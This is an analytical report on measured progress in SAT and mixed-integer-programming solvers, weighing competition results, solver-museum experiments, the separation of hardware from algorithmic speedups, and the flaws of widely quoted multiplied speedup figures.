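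The table below shows how some of these solvers did on three sets of formulas. The counts for the 2022 and 2023 sets are from the 2024 talk, and those for the 2011 set are from Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution*.

| Solver | Main novelty | 2011 set (300) | 2022 set (400) | 2023 set (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1997) | clause learning | 35 | 7 | 15 |
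| Chaff (2001) | fast propagation, guesses based on recent conflicts | 103 | 47 | 87 |
| MiniSat (2005) | shorter learned clauses | 153 | 135 | 110 |
| MiniSat (2008) | built-in preprocessing | 193 | 190 | 141 |
| Glucose (2011) | better choice of learned clauses to keep | 212 | 191 | 165 |
| Lingeling (2014) | advanced inprocessing | 203 | 205 | 176 |
| MapleCOMSPS (2016) | mode switching | 217 | 237 | 181 |
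| CaDiCaL (2019) | guesses based on the best partial solution | 229 | 266 | 256 |
| Kissat (2021) | refinements of CaDiCaL's methods | 245 | 284 | 223 |
| SBVA-CaDiCaL (2023) | adding new variables | 235 | 272 | 285 |

Clause learning did little by itself. On the 2022 formulas, Grasp solved 7, half as many as the DPLL solver that had won the first competition in 1992. Chaff made learning effective and solved 47. It watches two entries in each clause and checks the clause only when one of them becomes false, which makes propagation much faster. When it guesses, it gives priority to variables that appeared in recent conflicts. Knuth's CDCL solver came after Chaff and includes both ideas, which helps explain its large lead over his DPLL solver.

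Biere and colleagues see the next big jump around 2006 and credit it to preprocessing, which eliminates variables by combining clauses before the search starts. Their tables only partly support this. The 2005 competition winner, SatELite-GTI, joined a preprocessor to MiniSat and solved 148 formulas from the 2022 competition set. But the 2005 version of MiniSat solved 135 without a preprocessor, while BerkMin, a leading solver of 2003, solved 77. Over seven competition sets from 2002 to 2023, SatELite-GTI solved 814 formulas and MiniSat 821. A good deal of the jump therefore came from MiniSat itself, although SatELite-GTI may contain a different release of MiniSat from the one tested alone. The effect of preprocessing is clearer in the 2008 version of MiniSat, which had it built in and solved 190 formulas from the 2022 set, against 147 for the 2006 version.

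Inprocessing, which repeats such simplifications during the search, took longer to improve results. The solvers that introduced it, PrecoSAT in 2009 and CryptoMiniSat in 2010, solved 173 and 183 of the 2022 formulas, fewer than the 2008 MiniSat. Lingeling reached 205 by 2014. Its lead over MiniSat was wider on a larger collection of 5,355 competition formulas, of which it solved 3,470 and MiniSat solved 3,027.

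Mode switching brought a clearer gain in 2016. Solvers tend to do better on satisfiable formulas when they restart rarely and on unsatisfiable ones when they restart often. MapleCOMSPS switched between the two modes and solved 237 of the 2022 formulas. The winners of 2017 and 2018 built on it and also solved 237 each. The count then rose to 266 with CaDiCaL in 2019 and 284 with the 2021 version of Kissat. Both keep returning to the best partial solution found so far. Kissat also uses local search, which starts from a complete assignment and flips variables to reduce the number of violated clauses.

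Each winner combined several changes, so comparing winners can't isolate the effect of any one change. Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, in *Assessing Progress in SAT Solvers Through the Lens of Incremental SAT*, built one solver whose recent techniques they could switch on and off. On 1,550 formulas from the competitions of 2017 to 2020, adding local search and the resets that go with it raised the number solved from 889 to 978. The whole gain came from satisfiable formulas, where the number solved rose from 474 to 586, but the number of unsatisfiable formulas solved fell from 415 to 392.

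### The dispute over breakthroughs

João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah, who introduced clause learning with Grasp, said in talks in 2019 and 2023 respectively that there had been "no major performance breakthrough" for nearly two decades. Biere and colleagues set up the museum partly to refute this claim, and they consider it disproved.

Solvers kept improving. On the same machines, the 2003 BerkMin solved 77 of the 2022 formulas and the 2021 Kissat solved 284. Biere and colleagues acknowledge that developers tune their solvers on past competition formulas, but the 2021 Kissat came first on formulas that its developers had never seen. The museum's creators also acknowledge that they all enter or organise the competitions and so have an interest in showing progress.

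Another objection, from Laurent Simon, a co-founder of the modern competition series, is that recent competitions may select formulas in a way that favours recent solvers. Biere and colleagues reply that progress is just as clear on the 2011 set, and the results support them. The 2021 solver Kissat solved 16% more of the 2011 formulas than the 2011 solver Glucose, and 49% more of the 2022 formulas. But Glucose had left only 88 of the 2011 formulas unsolved, so there was less room to improve on that set. Kissat left 38% fewer formulas unsolved than Glucose on the 2011 set and 44% fewer on the 2022 set.

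The sceptics' best evidence concerns incremental solving, in which an application calls a solver hundreds or thousands of times on slightly different versions of one formula and keeps the learned clauses between calls. Many applications work this way. Kochemazov and colleagues tested incremental solving on two tasks: satisfying as many clauses as possible when a formula has no solution, and finding a minimal set of clauses that contradict each other.

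With all its features switched on, the adjustable solver solved 978 ordinary competition formulas, compared with 666 for a 2013 version of Glucose and 603 for the 2008 MiniSat. That advantage disappeared when the solvers ran inside the incremental applications. The table shows the overall PAR-2 scores, where lower is better.

| Solver inside the incremental applications | PAR-2 |
|---|---|
| MiniSat (2008) | 2,303 |
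| Glucose (2013) | 2,062 |
| Adjustable solver, techniques up to 2016 | 2,056 |
| Adjustable solver, techniques up to 2019 | 2,134 |
| Adjustable solver, techniques up to 2020 | 2,754 |

The solver did worse than the 12-year-old MiniSat when it used all the techniques of 2020. Careful engineering might recover some of the lost performance, because Kochemazov and colleagues had not adapted those techniques to incremental use, and their version ran local search again at the start of every call. Biere and colleagues point to another incremental task, finding the variables that have the same value in every solution, where CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a wide margin. So the advantage of newer solvers carries over to only some applications.

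Whether the newer solvers beat the older one depends on which year's competition formulas they run on. On the 2022 set, the Kissat versions that won in 2020, 2021 and 2022 solved 276, 284 and 281 formulas, while the 2019 CaDiCaL solved 266. On the 2023 set, CaDiCaL solved 256 and the three Kissats solved 220, 223 and 232, so that set alone would suggest that the three winners were worse than the 2019 solver.

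One likely cause is that teams entering a competition also supply formulas for it. In 2023, several teams submitted hard combinatorial problems, including pigeonhole formulas, that suited techniques they had just added to their solvers. Biere and colleagues acknowledge that this practice may create a large bias.

That year's winner, SBVA-CaDiCaL, adds a variable when that reduces the number of clauses. For example, it can replace the six clauses (a or d), (a or e), (b or d), (b or e), (c or d) and (c or e) with five: (not x or a), (not x or b), (not x or c), (x or d) and (x or e). These added variables are a limited form of the abbreviations that give pigeonhole formulas short proofs, which plain CDCL cannot find. SBVA-CaDiCaL solved 285 of the 2023 formulas, but on the 2022 set it came fourth among the winners.

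The reversal shows that differences of ten or twenty formulas between recent winners are weak evidence of general progress. The longer trend still holds, since even the 2019 CaDiCaL, which nobody could have designed for the 2023 formulas, solved 115 more of them than the 2008 MiniSat. A 2024 development version of Kissat solved the most formulas in both sets (301 and 290), but its developers already had access to both. New winners followed in 2025 and 2026.

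The remaining dispute is mostly about the word "breakthrough". Chaff solved 1,715 of the collection's 5,355 formulas, more than twice Grasp's 795. No later winner in the museum beat the best earlier one by more than about a quarter. That comparison is a little unfair to later solvers, since a count can't keep doubling as it approaches the size of the collection. But nearly all the main competition winners since Chaff have used the same basic method. In a 2023 article, Fichte and colleagues call the years around the millennium the revolution and everything since evolution, which fits the museum's data better than either side's slogan.

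### Solved formulas and solvable size

The choice of memory limit affects both experiments. Fichte and colleagues did not use the newer competition sets because many of the formulas were too large for the old machine, and they capped memory at 512 megabytes on both machines. Their comparison therefore leaves out formulas that fit in memory only on newer hardware, and it probably understates the value of hardware. Biere and colleagues gave every solver 127 gigabytes, so some of what they measure as algorithmic progress may depend on memory that no desktop machine had in 2003.

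Neither experiment measures how large a problem the solvers can handle. The rise from 190 solved formulas to 284 between 2008 and 2021 could reflect a tenfold speedup or a thousandfold one, depending on how far the newly solved formulas lay beyond the old limit. In a matching study of integer-programming solvers, Koch and colleagues report speedups on individual instances as well as the number of instances solved.

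The two experiments also cannot show whether newer solvers have a lower base b or only a lower constant c. Testing that would require formulas of increasing size from a single family, but competition sets mix many families and contain only a few formulas from each. The 2022 rules, for example, allowed at most 14 of the 400 formulas to come from any one research group.

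## Twenty years of integer-programming solvers compared

Koch and colleagues ran commercial integer-programming solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the same instances. They measured speed on the instances that both generations could solve and separately counted those that only the newer generation could solve.

For MIPs, the older generation was CPLEX 7.0 (2000) and Xpress 14.10 (2002), and the newer one was CPLEX 12.10, Gurobi 9.0 and Xpress 8.11, from 2019 and 2020. The LP comparison added MOSEK to both generations and COPT, a recent arrival, to the newer one. Only the fastest time in each generation counted, so the comparison is between two virtual best solvers.

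That choice matters a lot. On an earlier benchmark, the three leading solvers had about the same average speed but differed by up to a factor of 1,000 on individual instances. In slides on the study, Koch and colleagues report that picking the best solver for each MIPLIB 2017 instance solves more instances within two seconds than picking the worst does within four hours.

Comparisons over such a long period are rare, partly because old solvers are hard to run. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch, in *Progress in Academic Computational Integer Programming*, describe what it would take to repeat one experiment from the late 1990s. Their institute still had a suitable machine, which was about to go to a museum, but it had no compiler. The program also needed an old version of CPLEX whose licences had expired, and IBM, which by then owned CPLEX, was unwilling to release it. For the 2001–2020 comparison,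 the vendors supplied their old versions, but some of these failed to run on one of the newer systems.

### Separating hardware from algorithms

To measure hardware progress alone, Koch and colleagues ran the same program on an 870 MHz Pentium III from around 2001 and on an eight-core 3.6 GHz Intel i7. They first solved 33 LPs on both machines with one of CPLEX 7's LP methods. The new machine was 21 times faster on average, with speedups ranging from 16 to almost 47 times.

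The other test used CPLEX's network simplex code, which finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network. The 2000 and 2019 versions took the same number of steps on every problem, so the code had apparently not changed. On 16 problems it averaged 1,146 seconds on the old machine and 56 on the new one, again a speedup of about 20 times. When other programs kept all the new machine's cores busy, its average rose to 121 seconds and the speedup fell to 9.5 times.

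Koch and colleagues settled on 20. Both tests measure LP-type code on an otherwise idle machine, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much the same hardware speeds up a full MIP search.

The comparison also only partly separates algorithmic gains from hardware gains. The old MIP solvers could use only one core. Koch and colleagues ran each new solver with one thread (a single stream of work) and with eight, and kept the better time. Some of the gain they call algorithmic therefore comes from extra cores. The new MIP times are also the best of six runs, from three solvers with two settings each, while the old times are the best of two. This gives the newer generation a small advantage unrelated to progress in any one solver.

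### Speedups on instances that both generations solved

To hold hardware fixed, both generations of solvers were run on the new machine for up to 24 hours per instance. Both solved 56 of 60 LPs and 105 of 339 MIPs, with the MIPs taken from the 2003, 2010 and 2017 editions of MIPLIB. On these instances, better algorithms made LP solving about nine times faster and MIP solving about 50 times faster, measured by the shifted geometric mean. Over 20 years, the MIP speedup is equivalent to 22% a year, compared with about 16% a year for the 20-fold speedup from hardware.

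Multiplying by the hardware factor gives total speedups of 180 times for LPs and 1,000 times for MIPs. A MIP that took 15 minutes in 2001 would now take less than a second.

Few individual instances are close to the average of 50, though. To illustrate the spread, Koch and colleagues picked nine MIPs and compared the old solvers on the old machine with the new solvers on the new one. A node in the table below is one part of the problem that branch and bound examines.

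| Instance | Speedup | Seconds, old | Seconds, new | Nodes, old | Nodes, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neos1171737 | 43,725 | 116,745 | 2.67 | 28,354 | 1 |
| bell5 | 13,700 | 411 | 0.03 | 687,056 | 915 |
| cap6000 | 2,680 | 268 | 0.10 | 16,768 | 1 |
| qiu | 935 | 1,393 | 1.49 | 36,452 | 4,434 |
| air05 | 209 | 440 | 2.11 | 1,961 | 2,189 |
| mod011 | 160 | 926 | 5.77 | 16,671 | 3,288 |
| neos-1122047 | 62 | 79 | 1.28 | 64 | 1 |
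| mas76 | 57 | 198 | 3.50 | 467,454 | 192,719 |
| nw04 | 33 | 54 | 1.62 | 131 | 24 |

Dividing the speedups by 20 to account for faster hardware leaves a software gain of less than 2-fold on nw04 and more than 2,000-fold on neos1171737. The old solvers needed 32 hours for neos1171737, which the new ones solve at the first node, before any branching. The largest speedups all come from searching far fewer nodes, which is the aim of cutting planes, presolving and better heuristics. But air05 became 209 times faster even though its node count rose slightly, so the new solvers must also do much less work per node.

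On mas76, the choice of solver matters more than its age. The slowest new solver took 45 seconds with one thread. That is only about four times faster than the best old solver on the Pentium III, and the newer machine's clock speed is higher by roughly the same factor.

*Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) reports the same sharp drop between two versions of CPLEX on a supply-chain model. CPLEX 5.0, from 1997, needed 489,870 nodes and almost an hour to solve the model, while CPLEX 11.0, from 2007, needed 12 nodes and 0.63 seconds.

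This kind of progress makes poor use of recent hardware. New processors mainly offer more cores, and a MIP solver uses extra cores mainly to examine more nodes at once, so an instance that needs only one node gains little from them. Of the 339 MIPs, the old solvers solved two at the first node and the new ones solved 25. In the SAT time-leap experiment, the newer machine helped newer solvers more than older ones, but Koch and colleagues see hardware and algorithms in integer programming as now developing in somewhat different directions.

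Single running times are also noisy. Listing the same constraints in a different order can change a solver's running time drastically without changing the problem. Koch and colleagues made ten reordered copies of each instance that both generations could solve and scored how much the node counts varied. The new solvers were more predictable, at least with one thread. Their average score was 0.070, compared with 0.138 for the old solvers, but it rose to 0.114 with eight threads.

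### Instances beyond every old solver

The speedup of 50 leaves out most of the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark. No old solver could solve 149 of its 240 instances (62%) within 24 hours, even on the new machine. The new solvers took a geometric mean of 104 seconds on these. They solved 123 of them in less than ten minutes and all but two in less than an hour. All three new solvers could solve 105 of the 149 within six hours, and only 12 instances were solved by just one solver. The market split problem markshare2 was among the ten slowest.

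Koch and colleagues reject the 830-fold speedup obtained by dividing 24 hours by 104 seconds, because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have needed.

Scores for the whole benchmark have the same weakness, as their full results for MIPLIB 2017 show.

| Time charged for an unsolved instance | One-hour limit | 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| The limit | 37 | 335 |
| 10 times the limit | 226 | 1,647 |
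| 100 times the limit | 1,374 | 8,125 |

The 62% also needs some caution. According to the slides, an instance could enter the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark only if at least one solver of that time finished it within four hours and at least half of the solvers needed ten seconds or more. Those rules favour the newer generation because they exclude problems that are too hard or trivial for modern solvers. Koch and colleagues also acknowledge that developers have tuned their solvers heavily on MIPLIB instances.

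The MIPLIB 2003 benchmark set gives a fairer test, because its maintainers chose the 60 problems without knowing which ones later solvers would be able to solve. When it appeared, 22 were easy, meaning that a good solver could finish them within an hour on an ordinary PC, and another 35 had no known optimal solution. Koch, Achterberg and colleagues report in *MIPLIB 2010* that by the end of 2010, 41 were easy and only four still had no known optimal solution. Hardware also improved over those years, so better algorithms explain only part of this progress.

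For LPs, by contrast, the old solvers could solve every test problem that the new ones could, given enough time and memory. Hard LPs are mostly hard because of their size. The LP zib03, made public in 2008, has 29 million variables, and no solver could handle it at first. In 2009, CPLEX solved it in 139 days. Modern software on a machine with 88 cores now solves it in 16.5 hours, about 200 times faster.

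### A frontier that faster machines barely move

Koch and colleagues explain the two results with a sketch that plots the time each instance takes, with instances ordered from quickest to slowest. The curve stays low for a long stretch and then turns almost straight up where the solvable instances run out.

A faster machine divides every running time by the same factor. This lowers the flat part of the curve and sharpens the bend, but it hardly moves the steep part, because few unsolved instances are close to being solvable. Better algorithms can greatly reduce the running times of instances far up the steep part, which moves the whole steep part outward. In the sketch, the steep part has the same shape in 2020 as in 2001 but is further to the right.

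One count supports the sketch, which does not plot actual data. The old solvers solved only 14 more instances when given 24 hours instead of 2, which is 12 times as much computing. If every further factor of 12 added another 14, they would need about 300 billion times as much computing to solve the 149 instances they missed in MIPLIB 2017. This extrapolation is crude because the gain may not stay at 14. Still, the new algorithms solved all 149 on the same machine.

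An instance can be trivial for one algorithm and out of reach for another, however fast the computer. Bixby describes a customer's model with 51 whole-number variables on which branch and bound had made no progress after 1.4 days and 32 million nodes. He reduces the difficulty to a problem much like this one: maximise x + y subject to 2x + 2y ≤ 1, where x and y may be any whole numbers, including negative ones.

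The LP optimum is 0.5. If the solver requires x ≤ 0, the LP can still reach 0.5 by setting y = 0.5. If it then requires y ≥ 1, the LP sets x = −0.5. Some subproblem always keeps a bound of 0.5, so plain branch and bound never finishes. But halving the constraint gives x + y ≤ 0.5, and since x + y is an integer, it can be at most 0. A presolver that makes this deduction solves the problem immediately.

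Other instances have stayed hard despite both kinds of progress. One is dano3mip, from MIPLIB 2003, where the task is to design a network of links among 24 nodes that minimizes the heaviest traffic on any link. The best known solution has a value of 665.6, while the LP relaxation proves only that no solution can be below 576.2. Gurobi's cutting planes raise that bound to just 577.8. Branching has to close the remaining gap, and no solver had done so as of 2022.

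Koch and colleagues expect diminishing returns from both hardware and algorithms. They expect that more and faster cores will not make many more instances solvable. They also report that each new algorithmic idea helps a smaller subset of instances than earlier ideas did, though they base this on solver developers' experience and give no measurements. If they are right, making more instances solvable at a steady rate takes a growing number of ideas. They say that every solver release still brings significant gains, while hardware speedups have mostly ended.

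### Earlier studies of CPLEX

Several earlier studies compared versions of a single solver, CPLEX. The table gives four of them as Koch and colleagues summarise them, with yearly rates calculated from the dates.

| Study | Problems | Period | Instances | Average speedup | Per year | Speedup on harder instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bixby (2002) | LP | 1997–2001 | 677 | 2.3 | 23% | over 20, on the largest models |
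| Bixby and colleagues (2004) | MIP | 1997–2002 | 758 | about 12 | 64% | 528, where the old version took over 27 hours |
| Lodi (2010) | MIP | 1991–2007 | 1,734 | 67.9 | 30% | not stated |
| Achterberg and Wunderling (2013) | MIP | 2002–2012 | 2,928 | 4.71 | 17% | up to 78.6 |

The speedup is much larger on hard instances in every study that reports them separately. The averages therefore depend on how many easy models each collection contained, and the yearly rates are not strictly comparable. Time limits also lower the measured speedups. In the study by Achterberg and Wunderling, the old version reached the 10,000-second limit on 732 models and the new one on only 87.

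Progress seems to have slowed after 2002, but mainly because one release in the late 1990s was exceptional. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, recounts that commercial MIP solvers used much the same search methods from the 1970s until the late 1990s, while theorists published three decades of work on cutting planes and related techniques. In 1998, the developers of CPLEX systematically added as many of these ideas as they could to version 6.5, which was more than ten times faster than the previous release.

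A year's speedup can be a poor measure of that year's research. Much of the 1998 speedup, for example, came from ideas published decades earlier.

LP solvers made their fastest gains earlier. Bixby estimates that better algorithms made LP solving about 3,300 times faster between 1988 and 2004, twice the gain from hardware, but he saw essentially no improvement in the standard LP algorithms between 2004 and 2012. The ninefold gain that Koch and colleagues found for the two decades after 2001 is consistent with that slowdown. The slowdown also affects MIPs, because every MIP solver spends much of its time solving LPs. Bixby estimates that about 2% of real-world MIPs cannot be solved solely because their underlying LPs are too difficult.

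### Where the factors in the millions come from

Figures much larger than 1,000 circulate outside the field. The best known is a factor of 43 million, from *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report by PCAST, the council that advises the US president on science and technology. According to the report, the mathematician Martin Grötschel observed that one production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms for about 43,000.

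Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, traces the example to slides from a talk Grötschel gave in 2009 and thinks it was very likely chosen to show a large speedup. The underlying experiment, which appears in Bixby's slides, used an LP with about 1.6 million variables. The 1988 version of CPLEX, started in November 2002 on a 2 GHz Pentium 4, took 29.8 days. The 2003 version took 59.1 seconds on the same type of machine, which is about 43,500 times faster.

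The algorithmic part was measured, but on a single problem, and it is 13 times Bixby's average for LPs over roughly the same period. The 82 years are almost certainly an extrapolation, since 29.8 days times 1,000 is just under 82 years. A computer from 1988 probably could not have held the problem in memory. Koch and colleagues mention that the largest LP a machine with 512 megabytes could handle in 1999 was only slightly bigger than this one.

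The large speedups reported for MIPs come from multiplying the gains of successive releases. In late 2007 Bixby, a founder of both CPLEX and Gurobi, ran twelve versions of CPLEX on 1,892 real-world models with a time limit of 30,000 seconds. He compared each version with the next on the models that at least one of the two could solve, and took the geometric mean of the speedups. Multiplying the eleven means gave a total speedup of more than 29,000 times. Grötschel (2014), in *Future perspectives of optimization*, shows the same figure and credits Bixby.

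Multiplying the speedups would be harmless if every comparison used the same models and every run finished, because the intermediate times would cancel out. But the set of models changes from one comparison to the next. Suppose three versions run on two models with a limit of 10,000 seconds.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 1,000 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Model Q | just over 10,000 s | just over 10,000 s | 100 s |

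Each model has become about 100 times faster to solve. Between versions 1 and 2, neither version solves Q, so only P counts and the speedup is 100. Between versions 2 and 3, P has a speedup of 1 and Q of 100, which gives a geometric mean of 10. Multiplying the two results gives 1,000, which is ten times too high because it combines the early gain on easy models with the later gain on hard ones, as if every model had both.

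The product can also be too low. If version 1 would have needed a year to solve Q, the time limit hides most of the improvement.

Lodi's study directly compared the first and last of the same CPLEX versions, with the same time limit and apparently on nearly the same models. It found a speedup of 67.9, less than 1/400 of Bixby's product. Lodi's figure is too low, because the 1991 version timed out on most of the models and the time limit caps the measured speedup on each of those. The true average for these models is unknown, and finding it would require running the 1991 version for years.

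Bixby extends the chain by treating Gurobi 1.0, from 2009, as equal to CPLEX 11.0 and multiplying by the speedups from later Gurobi releases. By 2015 his total was over 1.1 million. Bixby (2017), a later version of the same talk, raised it to over 1.3 million, or a factor of 1.8 a year. His estimates for individual steps have changed over time, though. For the step from Gurobi 1.0 to 5.0, he gave a factor of 16.2 in 2012, 12.8 in 2015 and 9.3 in 2017.

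Others multiply the speedup from better algorithms by the speedup from faster hardware. Koch, Achterberg and colleagues combined an algorithmic factor of 55,000 with faster machines to get a total speedup of 100 million over 20 years. They warned that this might make all MIPs seem easy, when 134 of the 361 instances in their library were still unsolved. The operations researcher Dimitris Bertsimas has popularised totals calculated the same way. In *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, Mittelmann puts the historic speedup at one trillion.

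The choice of method also affects how large the gains from algorithms look relative to those from hardware. Bixby writes that a then-current solver on a 1991 machine would be about 300 times faster than a 1991 solver on a then-current machine. Koch and colleagues measured speedups from 2001 to 2020 of 50 times from algorithms and 20 times from hardware, which would make a 2020 solver on a 2001 machine only 2.5 times faster than a 2001 solver on a 2020 machine.

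Part of that difference is real, because Bixby's period includes the large jump of 1998. But his multiplied speedups for Gurobi alone come to about 43 between 2009 and 2017, nearly the 50 that Koch and colleagues found for the whole two decades. Their figure is an underestimate for the field, but it describes a specific set of 105 problems that both generations of solvers solved.

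## Yearly records from competitions and software releases

Comparing solvers two decades apart gives only an average rate of progress. SAT competitions and software releases produce new figures almost every year, so they could show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. But the test problems and machines change almost as often as the solvers, which makes the yearly figures hard to compare.

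### SAT competitions from 2007 to 2011

Grace avoided this problem by looking for formulas that the organisers had used more than once. The competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011 used 1,294 industrial and handcrafted formulas, of which 189 appeared in two consecutive competitions and had been solved. For each of these 189, she divided the fastest solving time in the later competition by the fastest in the earlier one, in effect comparing two virtual best solvers.

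The ratio averaged 0.65, so a formula took 35% less time after two years, or about 19% less each year. This is a 24% yearly gain in speed, close to the 22% that Koch and colleagues later found for MIP solvers, although the two studies average differently. The ratios were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, apart from a few formulas that took longer. If the spread were perfectly even, Grace's method would give a twofold speedup and the geometric mean would give a 2.7-fold one.

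The table shows the yearly cut in running time, with the number of formulas in brackets.

| Fastest time in the earlier competition | 2007–2009 | 2009–2011 | Both intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 8% (18) | 21% (2) | 9% (20) |
| 1 to 100 seconds | 12% (47) | 21% (12) | 14% (59) |
| Over 100 seconds | 16% (73) | 43% (37) | 24% (110) |
| All | 13% (138) | 36% (51) | 19% (189) |

The rate of progress appears to have almost tripled after 2009. The larger share of hard formulas in the later interval explains little of this increase. With the same mix of difficulties as in 2007–2009, the later cut would still have been about 32% a year.

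A hardware change may explain more. The 2007 and 2009 competitions ran on the same type of machine, with 2 gigabytes of memory. The 2011 machine had a slightly slower clock but 32 gigabytes of memory and four times the cache. Grace doubts that this accounts for the whole difference, and she may be right, but modern SAT solvers seem to depend heavily on cache. Only the 13% figure for 2007–2009, equivalent to a 15% yearly gain in speed, measures software alone.

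Harder formulas improved more. If that is a general rule, progress on any one formula should slow as it becomes easier. But the comparison probably produces some of the pattern. Running times depend partly on luck, so a formula that some solver happened to finish in half a second will tend to take longer next time. A hard formula that became much slower could hit the time limit and drop out of the comparison, which raises the average improvement of those that remain. Formulas that nobody could solve until the later competition also drop out, and those may have improved the most.

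Developers could also have tuned their solvers on the published formulas. Grace thinks this effect was small, because solvers improved more on random formulas, which the organisers generate afresh each time. Her figures only partly support this. For each type of random formula, she took the 25th and 75th percentiles of the best solving times. The 75th percentile fell by 29% a year, but the 25th fell by only 12%, less than the 19% for the reused formulas.

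Grace puts the gain at 5–15% a year in her summary and at around 10% in her conclusion. She doesn't reconcile either figure with her tables, which are the better guide. The range covers two of her averages for 2007–2009, the 13% above and the 6% for the 25th percentile of random formulas, so she may have given more weight to the years with constant hardware. But it leaves out the 23% for the 75th percentile in the same years.

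### Whether solvers are typical of algorithms

Grace also studied game playing, factoring, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. Across the six areas, she estimates that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. The SAT figures fall near the bottom of that range. Hardware that doubles in speed every two years gains 41% a year. On a logarithmic scale, the 24% SAT gain is about 60% as large as the hardware gain, and the software-only SAT gain of 15% is about 40% as large.

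Grace warns that people may single out a field because it progressed quickly. Her SAT data, for example, include a set of formulas that Marques-Silva chose to illustrate fast progress. One took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a speedup of more than 16,000 times. Even in that set, another formula, c6288, was still unsolved in 2008. Grace therefore trusts competitions more than retrospective surveys, and problems picked early more than problems picked after some progress.

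By that standard, her own figure for MIP is weak. She reports that MIP solvers roughly doubled in speed every year, but that figure comes from Bixby, who multiplied together the speedups between successive versions of CPLEX. Lodi compared the first and last of those versions directly and found a far lower rate.

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, tried to avoid the selection problem by starting from textbooks. They note that the PCAST council's claim about algorithms outpacing hardware was based only on linear solvers, which may not be representative. They collected 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks. Each family consists of exact methods for a single problem, such as sorting. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it reduced the worst-case running time for large inputs.

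About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year. The typical rate of improvement depended on input size.

| Input size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 6% | 18% |
| One million | 15% | 30% |
| One billion | 28% | 43% |

These medians are based on worst-case bounds, so they are not directly comparable with the measured gains of SAT and MIP solvers, which look respectable beside them at 15 to 25% a year. No solver has won a SAT competition because of a better worst-case bound, so all the progress from Grasp to Kissat would count as zero in this study. The fastest-improving 14% are families that gained an exponential speedup, for example by going from exponential to polynomial time, which SAT and MIP solvers cannot do in the worst case unless P = NP.

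The textbook survey shows that rates of progress differ enormously between problems, so two kinds of solver are a poor sample for estimating the general rate of algorithmic progress.

Solver records also look smoother than the progress Sherry and Thompson find in algorithms, which improve in rare, large steps. This may be because solver developers combine dozens of techniques and can improve any of them in a given year. Sherry and Thompson also find that algorithmic progress slowed. In the 1970s, 34% of the algorithm families known by then improved, and the share fell later.

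### The SAT competitions of 2025 and 2026

The main track of the 2025 competition had 400 formulas and 26 sequential solvers. Codel and colleagues give the top three as follows.

| Solver | Satisfiable solved | Unsatisfiable solved | Total | PAR-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AE-Kissat-MAB | 173 | 154 | 327 | 2,265 |
| Kissat-public | 163 | 158 | 321 | 2,423 |
| Kissat-VSA | 157 | 160 | 317 | 2,478 |

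All three are versions of Kissat. The winner solved six more formulas than the runner-up, and its advantage came entirely from satisfiable ones. CaDiCaL solved the most unsatisfiable formulas, with 161. The leading solvers are now so close that a different selection of formulas could easily change their order.

The 2026 winner, satsuma-iter+kissat, solved 276 formulas, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report from SAtRes, a research group in Karlsruhe. The winner combines Kissat with Satsuma, a program for symmetry breaking. If swapping the variables a and b leaves a formula unchanged, every solution with a true and b false has a mirror image with a false and b true. A symmetry breaker can then add the clause (not a or b), which removes the first solution and keeps the second, so the solver no longer has to search for both. In the pigeonhole formula with 11 pigeons, the pigeons can trade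 places in about 40 million ways, so the potential saving is very large.

Symmetry breaking was already useful before 2026. BreakID-Kissat, which also breaks symmetries, placed second on satisfiable formulas in 2024 (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024, *SAT Competition 2024*). A combination of Satsuma and Kissat entered in 2025 but did not finish in the top three. Its successor won in 2026, which may reflect a better tool, more symmetrical formulas, or both. Running plain Kissat on the 2026 formulas would show how much the symmetry breaking contributed.

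The organisers replace most of the formulas each year, so the fall from 327 solved formulas to 276 does not mean that solvers got worse. In 2025, 184 of the 400 formulas were new, 116 were older submissions that no competition had used, and 100 came from an anniversary collection. For 2026, the organisers planned to use between 300 and 600 formulas.

The entry rules also tie the difficulty of the formulas to the ability of current solvers. Each team in the main track of the 2026 SAT Competition had to submit 20 new formulas. At least ten of these had to take MiniSat more than a minute but the team's own solver no more than an hour. As solvers improve, teams can submit harder formulas, so the number solved could stay the same for years while solvers became much faster.

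In 2025 the SAT Competition's main track moved to a cluster in Munich, where the memory limit was 30 gigabytes instead of 128. Several runs crashed while reading huge formulas or checking long proofs. According to the competition's rules, the track moved again in 2026, to a cluster in Karlsruhe with a 32-gigabyte limit.

Official competition results are good evidence of which solver was best in a given year, since all the entrants ran on the same formulas and machines. They could also be used to measure progress if the organisers ran one old solver, unchanged, alongside the entrants each year. Comparing each year's winner with that solver would control for changes in hardware and, roughly, in the difficulty of the formulas.

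### What Gurobi reports for its own solver

For MIP, the yearly figures come mostly from companies that sell solvers. Gurobi measures each release on a private library of more than 10,000 models, which outsiders cannot use to check the results. The table draws on Gurobi's *What's New* (version 14.0, November 2026), its *More Speed, More Ways to Solve* (version 13.0), and its announcements for the three versions before that.

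| Version | Speedup over the previous version, models over 1 second | Same, models over 100 seconds | Total speedup since version 1.1 (2009) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi 10.0 (2022) | 13% | 24% | more than 75 times |
| Gurobi 11.0 (2023) | 8.6% | 12.4% | 80 times |
| Gurobi 12.0 (2024) | 13.1% | 18.9% | 91 times |
| Gurobi 13.0 (2025) | 8.2% | 15.9% | 92 times |
| Gurobi 14.0 (2026) | 26%, difficulty not stated | not stated | 84 times |

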